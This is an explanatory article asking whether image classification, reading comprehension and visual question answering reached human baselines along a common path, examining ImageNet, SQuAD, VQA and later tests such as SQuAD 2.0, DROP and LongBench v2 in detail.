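# Do visual reasoning and reading comprehension follow the same path of AI progress as image classification?

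## Where does the claim of a common trajectory come from?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Because every system is tested on the same items, researchers can compare this year's best system with last year's. They can also compare it with people if the benchmark's authors or maintainers have reported a score for people, called the human baseline.

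According to Stanford University's annual survey of the field, AI systems passed the human baseline in image classification in 2015, in basic reading comprehension in 2017 and in visual reasoning in 2020. Naming the object in a photograph has little obvious connection with finding an answer in a paragraph of text. Yet the three dates lie within five years of one another, which makes it easy to conclude that AI systems will match people on any test before long. Judging whether three cases support that generalization requires first examining the tests themselves.

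### The three benchmarks

An image classification system names what a photograph shows. The usual benchmark comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

Each image in the contest has a single official label, even if it shows several objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the image indicates which fruit the label refers to. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image. A system's top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which one of its five guesses matches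 the label. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess.

Russakovsky and colleagues put the human baseline at a top-5 error of 5.1%. The 2014 winner had an error of 6.7%. The 2015 winner, a neural network called ResNet, had an error of 3.57%, according to the list of winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A benchmark's parity date is when the best published system first equals or exceeds the human baseline, so ImageNet's is 2015. Its time to parity, measured from release to parity date, is about five years if counted from the first contest, or six if counted from the dataset's publication in 2009. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest. ImageNet had reached saturation, meaning that the best systems scored so close together, and so near the maximum, that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

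The standard example for reading comprehension is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles, which yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The system has no list of options to choose from and must select a stretch of the passage, which always contains the correct answer.

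SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "19 October 1512" and a system returns "October 1512", its exact match score is 0. Both of the system's words are correct (a precision of 1), and they cover two of the three reference words (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.8 here. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions.

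The 2016 SQuAD paper reports a human baseline of 86.8% F1, against 51.0% for the team's own model. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, attributes a human F1 of 90.5% to the SQuAD team and adds a measurement of 80.7% by a different method. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2%. A system with an F1 of 88% would beat two of these four baselines and miss the other two, so the date of parity with humans depends on which baseline is used.

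Visual question answering combines pictures and language. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", on some 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes. They told the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that any person could easily answer by looking at the scene.

People do not always agree on the answer, since "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of the same object. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gathered ten human answers to each question and scored a system's answer as

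accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

If a system answers "six" and one of ten people gave the same answer, the system earns a third of a point. It earns the full point if at least three people gave that answer.

### Who made the claim

The dates 2015, 2017 and 2020 come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). One chart in the report covers nine benchmarks and shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. The report states that AI had passed human baselines on "a handful of benchmarks" and gives these three dates, plus 2021 for natural language inference (judging how one statement bears on another). It also names tasks on which AI still trailed people in 2023, including competition-level mathematics.

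The team picked one benchmark to represent each task, and a different benchmark could have given a different date. "Basic reading comprehension in 2017" refers to SQuAD 1.1, and "visual reasoning in 2020" refers to VQA. The same chart has a separate line for visual commonsense reasoning, a test on which AI had not yet caught up with humans in 2023. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI puts that test under the heading "Visual Reasoning". If the chart had used it to represent visual reasoning, it would not have shown AI reaching parity in 2020.

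The wording became broader a year later. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) again used one benchmark per task. It summarised the previous edition, which had relied on a handful of benchmarks, as having found AI ahead of people "across many tasks, with only a few exceptions". The chapter's first highlight reads "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever."

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made an earlier and more general claim in *Dynabench*. They wrote that machine learning models once needed decades to surpass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but now routinely do so within a few years of a new dataset's release. Their evidence was a chart of popular benchmarks on a common scale and the case of GLUE, a collection of language tests. GLUE's creators had judged that solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but it saturated within a year.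 By 2021 models also led the rankings on its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

Kiela and colleagues cited the speed of saturation as part of the case for building Dynabench, a platform on which people write test items to fool current models. In their view, models had beaten people only by "the narrow criteria used to define human performance", and existing benchmarks contained unintended regularities that made them too easy. They noted that adding one sentence to a passage could be enough to make a question-answering model answer wrongly. *NewsQA* had made a milder version of this argument in November 2016, within months of SQuAD's release. It gave the best published model's F1 of 77.8% as a reason to want harder datasets. Both papers treat fast progress on a benchmark as at least partly a sign of weakness in the benchmark.

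That reservation largely disappeared as the chart was reused. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a Contextual AI post, Kiela and three co-authors observed that prominent scientists and publications had used their 2021 figure as a quick demonstration of accelerating progress. They called it "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language benchmarks. Our World in Data then used the data in a public chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). Its editors relabelled each benchmark as a capability, so SQuAD 1.1 became "Reading comprehension" and ImageNet became "Image recognition". The chart therefore appears to show AI passing humans at reading comprehension, but the data cover only one set of questions about Wikipedia passages. None of the chart's twelve benchmarks tests visual question answering, so it does not support the date for visual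 reasoning.

### Four meanings of "the same trajectory"

Stanford HAI made a different claim from Kiela and colleagues, and neither said that image classification, reading comprehension and visual reasoning follow the same path. A reader who says they do could mean any of four things.

The claim could mean that the tasks reached the human baseline in the same calendar years. Stanford HAI's dates are direct evidence on this, but whether a spread of five years counts as "the same" is a matter of judgment.

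A different claim is that the benchmarks took the same time to reach parity. This is closer to what Kiela and colleagues had in mind, and it requires a release date as well as a parity date. Agrawal and colleagues published VQA in 2015, but Stanford HAI's 2024 table of benchmarks says it was introduced in 2017. With parity in 2020, the time to parity is five years from the first date and three from the second. Some of the parity dates are also open to dispute. Benchmarks that started in different years can't have both the same time to parity and the same parity year. The ImageNet contest began in 2010 and SQuAD appeared in 2016, so equal times to parity would put their parity dates six years apart.

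"The same trajectory" can also refer to the shape of the curve between release and parity. Scores might rise steadily, or stay flat for years and then jump. Stanford HAI described such a shape in 2024, when it wrote that scores on most benchmarks rise quickly soon after release and more slowly later. The scale of the chart affects how alike two curves look.

Finally, the claim may be that the three tasks improved for the same reasons. Kiela and colleagues attributed the rapid progress in language processing, "as with the rest of AI", to more computing power, better algorithms and, equally, the benchmarks that let researchers compare their models. If the same few advances improved results on all three tasks, a forecaster would have some reason to expect the next advance to help with other tasks too, but similar dates or similar curves do not show that the tasks had common causes.

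Any of the four can hold without the rest. The benchmarks in this table are invented.

| Invented benchmark | Released | Parity date | Time to parity | How the score rose | Why it rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | Equal gains every year | More training data |
| Reading handwriting | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years | No gain, then one jump | New network design |
| Summarising letters | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years | No gain, then one jump | New network design |
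| Reading maps | 2012 | 2022 | 10 years | Equal gains every year | A flaw in the test |
| Recognising voices | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years | No gain, then one jump | More training data |

Four other tasks each resemble naming birds in some respects but not others. Reading handwriting reached parity in the same year, 2015, but has nothing else in common with it. Summarising letters took just as long to reach parity, but over different years, by a different route and for a different reason. Scores for reading maps rose just as steadily but half as fast, and they rose because developers gradually learned to exploit a shortcut, meaning a regularity in the data that yields right answers without the ability being tested. Recognising voices improved for the same reason as naming birds but is otherwise different. Someone who knew only that birds and handwriting both reached parity in 2015 might wrongly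 conclude that they had followed the same trajectory.

Whether progress follows a general pattern matters most to people who build or rely on benchmarks. A new benchmark takes effort to make and is useful only while it still separates one system from another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months, and that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. If there is a general pattern, and in particular a regular time to human parity, the makers of the next benchmark could estimate its useful life at release, and a government that meant to rely on it could plan for its replacement. Without such a pattern, ImageNet, SQuAD and VQA offer no basis for predicting when AI will match humans on the next benchmark.

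## How did image classification reach the human baseline?

Progress in image classification is unusually easy to track across years because the ImageNet contest changed little. The organisers scored each system on photographs it had not seen, 150,000 in 2010 and 100,000 from 2011 on. After the first year, they kept the test labels secret.

Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added dog breeds to make the test more fine-grained. They still considered the yearly results comparable because the size of the task stayed about the same. They did not change the categories after 2012.

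The table below gives the top-5 error of each year's winner. The human baseline is a top-5 error of 5.1%, from one trained person on 1,500 test images. The last column, calculated from these errors, shows the share of the previous winner's mistakes that each winner eliminated.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of previous errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Team led by NEC Labs | 28.2% | – |
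| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | – | about 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% |

The 2016 figure is an estimate based on the 2017 error. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), which describes SENet, reports that this error was about 25% lower than the previous winner's. The table's 16.4% for AlexNet is for the version trained only on the contest's own data. A version trained on additional ImageNet photographs had an error of 15.3%.

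The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the error rate by 9.4 points. The winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did.

### Learned features replace hand-made ones

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Engineers first wrote procedures that turned each photograph into a long list of numbers describing features such as the directions of edges around many points. A standard statistical classifier then learned from the labelled photographs which lists went with which category. The results depended heavily on these handwritten procedures, and progress was slow.

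Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto removed that stage in 2012. Their system, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network that took in the pixels' raw colour values. Such a network has layers of small filters. Each filter is a grid of numerical weights that the network applies at every position in the image to map where a particular pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the labelled photographs, so nobody has to decide beforehand which patterns matter.

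AlexNet had 60 million weights, and adjusting them over more than a million photographs took an enormous amount of arithmetic. The Toronto team trained the network on graphics processors, chips that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The team also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them.

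The 2012 runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that still used hand-made features, had an error of 26.2%. That was slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the curve would have been flat that year, although the new dog breeds may have made the test harder.

Other teams quickly switched to deep convolutional networks, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. *Academic competitions* (2023), a review of such contests, describes the ImageNet challenge as a catalyst and a solid test bed for these methods, but not as their cause.

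### Deeper networks

Clarifai won in 2013 by averaging the outputs of several large convolutional networks. In 2014 the leading teams built networks with more layers. Some of GoogLeNet's layers compressed the data between steps, which let its designers add more layers and widen them with little extra computation. An Oxford team came second with VGG, a network of up to 19 layers that had an error of 7.3%.

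Extra layers let a network represent more complex patterns, but they also make it harder to train, partly because a signal passes through the weights of every layer in turn. If the random starting weights are slightly too small, the signal shrinks at each layer and has almost vanished by the last one. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out how large the starting weights should be.

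Suppose that each unit in a layer adds up n weighted inputs and then replaces any negative total with zero, as most leading networks did. From one layer to the next, the variance of the signal (a measure of its spread) is multiplied by

½ × n × Var(w),

where Var(w) is the variance of the starting weights. The ½ is there because the units discard negative totals. To keep the signal steady this product must equal 1, which requires weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n). An earlier recipe lacked the ½, so the variance halved at every layer. After 30 layers the signal's standard deviation would be about 33,000 times too small. When He and colleagues trained a 30-layer network, it learned with their starting weights and made no progress with the older ones.

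This mattered more for later networks than for the record set that February, because the record-setting networks had at most 22 layers, and both recipes worked at that depth. Part of the improvement came from a modified unit that lets some of the negative signal through. In a test on a 14-layer network, it cut the top-5 error from 13.3% to 12.8%.

The best single network in the paper had an error of 5.71%, which was worse than the human baseline of 5.1%. By combining several networks, He and colleagues reached 4.94%, to their knowledge the first result below the baseline. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, or 160 of the 100,000 test images.

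The larger step came in December, when the same four researchers at Microsoft described ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They found that top-1 error rose from 27.9% in an ordinary 18-layer network to 28.5% in a 34-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs it had trained on, so memorisation could not explain the result. A 34-layer network can match a trained 18-layer network exactly if the 16 extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so the training algorithm was failing to find a solution that existed.

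Their remedy was the residual connection, which carries a block's input x around the block and adds it to the output. The block then computes

F(x) + x,

where F(x) is whatever its layers have learned. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input alone, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x through several layers of weights. With residual connections, the top-1 error fell from 27.9% at 18 layers to 25.0% at 34. He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers, and a combination of their residual networks won the 2015 contest with the 3.57% in the table.

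SENet, the last winner, refined this kind of network by adding blocks. Each layer produces many pattern maps, and the blocks learn to strengthen some and weaken others depending on the image.

Better network designs and training methods account for most of the fall in error after 2012, from 16.4% to 3.57%. More labelled data explains little of it, because the contest's training set did not grow. Some teams added outside data, but this lowered AlexNet's error by only 1.1 points and Clarifai's by 0.5. Graphics processors were essential to AlexNet, but the later gains did not come simply from more computation. The 152-layer ResNet needs 11.3 billion operations per image, while the 19-layer VGG needs 19.6 billion.

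### The curve after parity

Measurements after the contest mostly use top-1 accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement. The best system in 2022 reached 91.0%, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an earlier edition of the Stanford survey. That was 27.7 percentage points above the best result a decade earlier, but only 0.1 points above 2021's. The record system used extra training data, and the best system without it reached 88.5%.

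Stanford HAI reported a further improvement of 1.54% for 2023. The record would then be about 92.4% if that figure is relative to the old score, or about 92.5% if it means percentage points. In the same report, Stanford HAI dropped ImageNet from its main benchmarks because scores on it had saturated.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition and appears in virtually every recent paper on a new vision architecture. But the top scores have hardly risen. The “strongest” of the ten models they tested, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the original labels, even though they had left out photographs that show none of the 1,000 categories.

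General-purpose models, which can discuss images as well as classify them, do worse on this test than specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. These models depend less on ImageNet's training labels, so they have had less opportunity to learn its conventions.

### Errors in the labels

Some ImageNet labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images in 2014 and found five wrong labels, a rate of 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the entire validation set, the 50,000 images researchers usually use to test systems outside the contest, and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category.

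At least part of this discrepancy comes from how the original labels were collected. Online workers were shown a photograph and a category, and decided whether the photograph contained an object from that category. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) attributes many of the dataset's problems to this kind of question and to the use of non-experts. A non-expert asked whether a photograph shows a Saharan horned viper will probably accept any horned snake on sand. Volkov and colleagues traced one such photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder.

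The 12% figure is also open to dispute. The seven new annotators were not experts on snakes or birds, and they saw suggestions from AI models as they worked. They also rewrote some category definitions, which could make old labels wrong.

If the estimate is roughly right, though, a system that always named an object correctly could match the original label on only about 88% of the images, so any higher score includes some agreement with wrong labels. In Volkov and colleagues' results, EVA-02 matched the original labels so often that it must have given the wrong answer on at least a third of the photographs whose label names a category they don't show. Systems can apparently gain the last few points of top-1 accuracy by taking a shortcut and learning the habits of the people who labelled the data.

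Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had raised this concern six years earlier in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They relabeled the validation set by a more careful procedure and re-scored recent systems, whose gains were "substantially smaller" than on the original labels. The new labels had fixed most of the errors, so Beyer and colleagues did not conclude that ImageNet was useless. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* offers some further reassurance. It had people judge the systems' answers directly and found that more accurate systems also made more human-like mistakes. Still, it was no longer easy to tell real progress from adaptation to the dataset's quirks.

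These findings cast more doubt on results from after parity than on earlier ones. When the error rate was 28.2%, many of the errors had nothing to do with faulty labels. Top-5 scoring is also more forgiving, because a system can include both the sidewinder and the horned viper among its five guesses.

### Tests on new photographs

Even with correct labels, accuracy on ImageNet would not show whether the systems can recognise objects outside it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this with ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images gathered by closely repeating the original procedure. A system that has learned the categories, and not just the peculiarities of the original photographs, should do about equally well on both sets.

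Volkov and colleagues compared the two sets in 2026, using GPT-5.4 and another recent model, SigLIP2-g. They looked only at images on which the models agreed. The models' shared answer contradicted the label for 4.7% of such images in the relabelled ImageNet and 11.2% in ImageNetV2. They attribute the difference to wrong labels in ImageNetV2, and estimate that there are at least 436. This assumes that both sets are equally hard for the models. If the ImageNetV2 photographs are harder, some of the supposed label errors are mistakes by the models.

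ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, is a more demanding test. Photographs on the internet follow patterns unrelated to the objects in them. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), for example, mentions classifiers that fail to recognise a wolf unless there is snow behind it. Barbu and colleagues therefore collected new photographs of ordinary indoor objects and controlled the camera's viewpoint. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and 18,574 of its images belong to them. Its licence forbids researchers to fine-tune their models on it. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the best systems of the time performed about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

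Some of that drop may not be a failure of recognition. ImageNet photographs often show a single object, while ObjectNet photographs tend to show several. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that Barbu and colleagues tested systems on whole scenes when those systems had been trained on individual objects. A system that correctly names the table under a teapot gets no credit if the label is "teapot".

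The gap has since narrowed, at least for some models. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g each matched the label on at least 58% of the shared ObjectNet images. On ImageNet's original labels, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% and SigLIP2-g scored 86.7%. Even if both scored only 58% on ObjectNet, their accuracy would have dropped less between the two datasets than that of the 2019 systems. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 categories and the ObjectNet figure covers only 113.

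Models are also less accurate when an image contains only one labelled object. Volkov and colleagues cropped the validation photographs so that each crop contained exactly one such object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 77.8% on the crops, and SigLIP2-g's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%. A crop has only one acceptable answer, while a whole photograph may have several, so part of the accuracy on whole photographs comes from being able to name whichever object is easiest.

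Toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects also still cause errors. Russakovsky and colleagues noticed this in GoogLeNet's mistakes in 2014, and all ten models in the 2026 study did worse on such images than on single-label photographs in general. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and about 4 lower for EVA-02, but EVA-02 still got 87% of them right, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4.

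## How did reading comprehension reach the human baseline, and what do newer reading tests show?

Reading comprehension reached its human baseline much faster than image classification did. SQuAD appeared in June 2016, and systems matched people on it 13 to 27 months later, depending on the score and human baseline used. Systems took at least five years to match people on ImageNet.

SQuAD's question writers had four minutes to write up to five questions about each paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, so that systems could not find answers just by searching for the wording of the question. In a sample of 192 questions, 64% differed in grammar from the sentence containing the answer, and a third used synonyms for its key words. But only 14% required combining information from several sentences, so for most questions a system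 just had to find the right sentence and select the right words in it.

The team's first system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and it relied on hand-made features, like the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011. It rated each candidate answer by features such as how many of the question's words appeared nearby. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its F1 was only 51.0%, because the hardest part was finding exactly where the answer began and ended. It did best on dates (72.1%), since a passage usually contains only a few, and much worse on clauses (34.3%). People scored 93.9% on dates and 84.5% on clauses.

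People also differ on where an answer begins and ends. One person may choose "movement of the monsoon trough" and another just "monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores articles, so the shorter answer gets an F1 of 0.67 against the longer one, but an exact match score of 0. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between human answers were of this kind rather than real disagreement about the answer.

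### Four possible parity dates

Stanford University keeps a public leaderboard for SQuAD and runs submitted systems on test questions it does not release. The table shows some of the record scores. The first row comes from the 2016 paper, and an asterisk marks an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 40.4% | 51.0% |
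| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks* | 71.6% | 80.4% |
| July 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader* | 77.8% | 85.3% |
| November 2017 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo* | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| January 2018 | r-net+* | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| September 2018 | nlnet* | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| October 2018 | BERT* | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6% | 95.7% |

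There are two human baselines for these scores. The 2016 paper, which used version 1.0 of the dataset, reported 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The leaderboard, which uses version 1.1, lists 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. Human parity therefore has four dates, one for each combination of baseline and metric.

| Human baseline | Parity on exact match | Parity on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper | 25 July 2017 | 17 November 2017 |
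| Leaderboard | 3 January 2018 | 26 September 2018 |

Stanford HAI's date of 2017 fits only the lower baseline. That comparison mixes the two versions of the dataset, although Rajpurkar and colleagues said results on both were similar. Stanford's own *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* used the higher baseline, an F1 of 91.2% on SQuAD 1.1, which no system reached until September 2018.

In January 2018, r-net+ matched a reference answer exactly slightly more often than people did, but its F1 was 2.7 points lower. Since an exact match always has an F1 of 100%, the remaining answers must have averaged about 50% for people and 34% for r-net+. When people missed the exact wording, they usually still had part of the answer, while r-net+ was more often completely wrong.

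### Attention and pretraining

F1 rose fastest in the first five months, from 51.0% to 80.4%. Research teams replaced the hand-made features with neural networks that used attention, which weighs the words of one text by their relevance to a word in another.

Take the passage that explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The network represents every word as a list of numbers. It compares the list for "falls" in the passage with the list for each of the m words in the question, which gives each question word a relevance score s. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

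weight of question word j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_m)).

If "fall" has a score of 3 and the other four words each have a score of 0, "fall" gets a weight of about 83% and the others about 4% each. The network adds the weighted average of the question words to its representation of "falls", and does the same for every other word in the passage. It then estimates, for each word, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The best span is the one whose start and end probabilities have the highest product.

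Many early attention models also used an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and carries information from one to the next. These models had to learn most of what they needed to know about how words combine from SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. Pretraining removes this limit by first training a model on a large amount of general text.

Two leaderboard entries provide a fairly clean test of the effect of pretraining. In September 2017 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence submitted a single attention model with an F1 of 81.0%. In November it submitted the same design with ELMo, which represents each word using a network pretrained to predict words in ordinary text, and F1 rose to 85.8%.

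Google's BERT took this further. Google pretrained it by hiding some of the words in a text and training it to predict them from the words on both sides. Google then fine-tuned the whole network on SQuAD, adding only a small output layer to find the start and end of the answer. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each layer directly relates every word in the question and passage to all the others.

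In October 2018 a single BERT model scored an F1 of 91.8%, higher than any earlier ensemble. According to *BERT* (2018), the full entry combined seven models. The developers had also fine-tuned it on additional question-answering data, but leaving this data out lowered the score by at most 0.4 points.

Pretraining does not account for all of BERT's advantage. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) reports an experiment that replaced BERT's transformer with an LSTM with the same number of layers. F1 fell from 90.1% to 83.4% on SQuAD's development set, which researchers use for testing during their own work. The network design therefore accounted for more than six points, at least in this setting.

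Microsoft's nlnet passed the higher human F1 baseline on SQuAD 1.1 on 26 September. BERT, which is often associated with machines overtaking people at reading, came nine days later. It is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed to nlnet because, as *BERT* notes, the leading entries had no up-to-date public descriptions.

Competing had also become cheap. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* reports that the cost of training a system to an F1 of 75% on SQuAD fell from $8 to 57 cents by December 2018. Most research groups could have afforded either amount, and dozens of teams submitted entries.

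### Distracting sentences

In July 2017, the month a system first passed one of the exact match baselines, Jia and Liang (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that the leading systems were fragile. They added to each SQuAD paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

To construct one, they replaced the question's names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. They made up a fake answer of the right type, combined it with the altered question into a statement, and had people correct the grammar. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A person can see that this is a different man at a different event,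 but the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%. The models evidently relied heavily on a shortcut, choosing words of the right type that were close to words from the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues had seen a hint of this a year earlier, when their logistic regression's accuracy dropped as the question's grammar diverged from the passage's, while people's accuracy stayed the same.

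The result is limited because all sixteen models predate BERT, and models trained on similar examples are not easily fooled by this method, as Jia and Liang later acknowledged in a paper with Rajpurkar. But a system that needs special training to ignore one irrelevant sentence has not learned to read in the way its score on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs suggests.

### Unanswerable questions

That later paper, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), introduced SQuAD 2.0. It traced the weakness to SQuAD 1.1's questions, which all had answers in the passage. A system could pick whatever looked most relevant without checking whether the passage supported it.

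Paid online workers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying passages did not answer, but each passage had to contain something that looked like an answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The correct response is to abstain, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a tempting choice. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting answers that the question writers had identified.

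In the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, the strongest system had an F1 of 66.3%, against a human baseline of 89.5%. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%, because nearly half of the test questions had no answer. On SQuAD 1.1, the same design had scored 85.8%, only 5.4 points below the human baseline.

Unanswerable questions written by hand were much harder for the best system than ones generated automatically. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried two automatic methods, pairing real questions with the wrong paragraph and swapping words according to fixed rules. The best system scored 83.0% and 89.6% on these two versions, but 67.6% on the human-written questions in the development set. However, 7 of a sample of 100 human-written questions turned out to have an answer.

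Systems matched the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 sooner than on its predecessor, even though the newer test was harder. The first systems appeared on the leaderboard on 30 May 2018. Less than ten months later, on 20 March 2019, an ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed both human baselines, with 87.1% exact match and an F1 of 89.47%, which was 0.02 points above the human F1.

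BERT was central this time. Before its release, the best F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 77.1%. Google's single BERT model reached 83.1% in November 2018. Alibaba's SLQA+ rose from 74.4% to 80.2% when the company added BERT. The ensemble that reached parity was also built on BERT, but it and its closest rivals had other improvements. Google, for instance, generated artificial questions to train its models.

SQuAD 2.0 was harder than SQuAD 1.1 for the systems of mid-2018, but a better method arrived a few months after its release. The size of the initial gap would have been a poor predictor of how long it would take to close. The record F1 rose only from 93.0% in April 2020 to 93.2% by June 2021, so this test had saturated too.

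### Exam questions and arithmetic

SQuAD covers only one kind of reading. *RACE* (2017) introduced a dataset based on English exams from Chinese schools. *EMBRACE* (2023), a study of the dataset, reports 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions for pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options and only one correct answer.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang pointed out that such questions emphasise interpretation and summarising more than SQuAD does. The correct option need not appear in the passage. But random guessing scores higher on them, getting about 25% of four-option questions right, compared with an F1 of 4.3% on SQuAD. A score of 50% therefore means something different on each test, and a chart that plots both as a percentage of the human baseline hides this.

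DROP, a test that requires simple calculations, shows how narrow the success on SQuAD was. Suppose a report on an American football game mentions field goals of 22, 35 and 41 yards, and the question is how much longer the longest was than the shortest. The answer, 19 yards, isn't in the text, so a system that can only select a span of the text can't give it.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,000 questions that require operations such as adding, counting or sorting. It came out in March 2019, the same month that systems passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0. The best existing systems had an F1 of 32.7% on DROP, while expert readers scored 96.4%. This gap suggests that the SQuAD result was weak evidence that machines could understand paragraphs.

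Early progress on DROP came from adding operations that reading comprehension models lacked. Dua and colleagues combined a reading comprehension model with simple numerical reasoning and reached 47.0%. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) extended this approach with a separate prediction method for each type of answer. These methods addressed DROP's particular demands, so a system could gain many points from them without getting better at the kind of question in SQuAD.

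### Long documents

All these tests use short passages. Samuel Bowman of New York University, whose group developed GLUE, told the AI Index in 2019 that researchers could now solve most classification benchmarks based on sentences or paragraphs, but had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". Much of the newer work on reading tests uses far longer texts.

*LongBench v2*, released in December 2024, has 503 four-option questions on documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. The documents include computer code and tables as well as prose. Nearly 100 highly educated people wrote the questions, and reviewers rejected those that were too easy. Human experts, who could search within the document, answered 53.7% correctly in 15 minutes.

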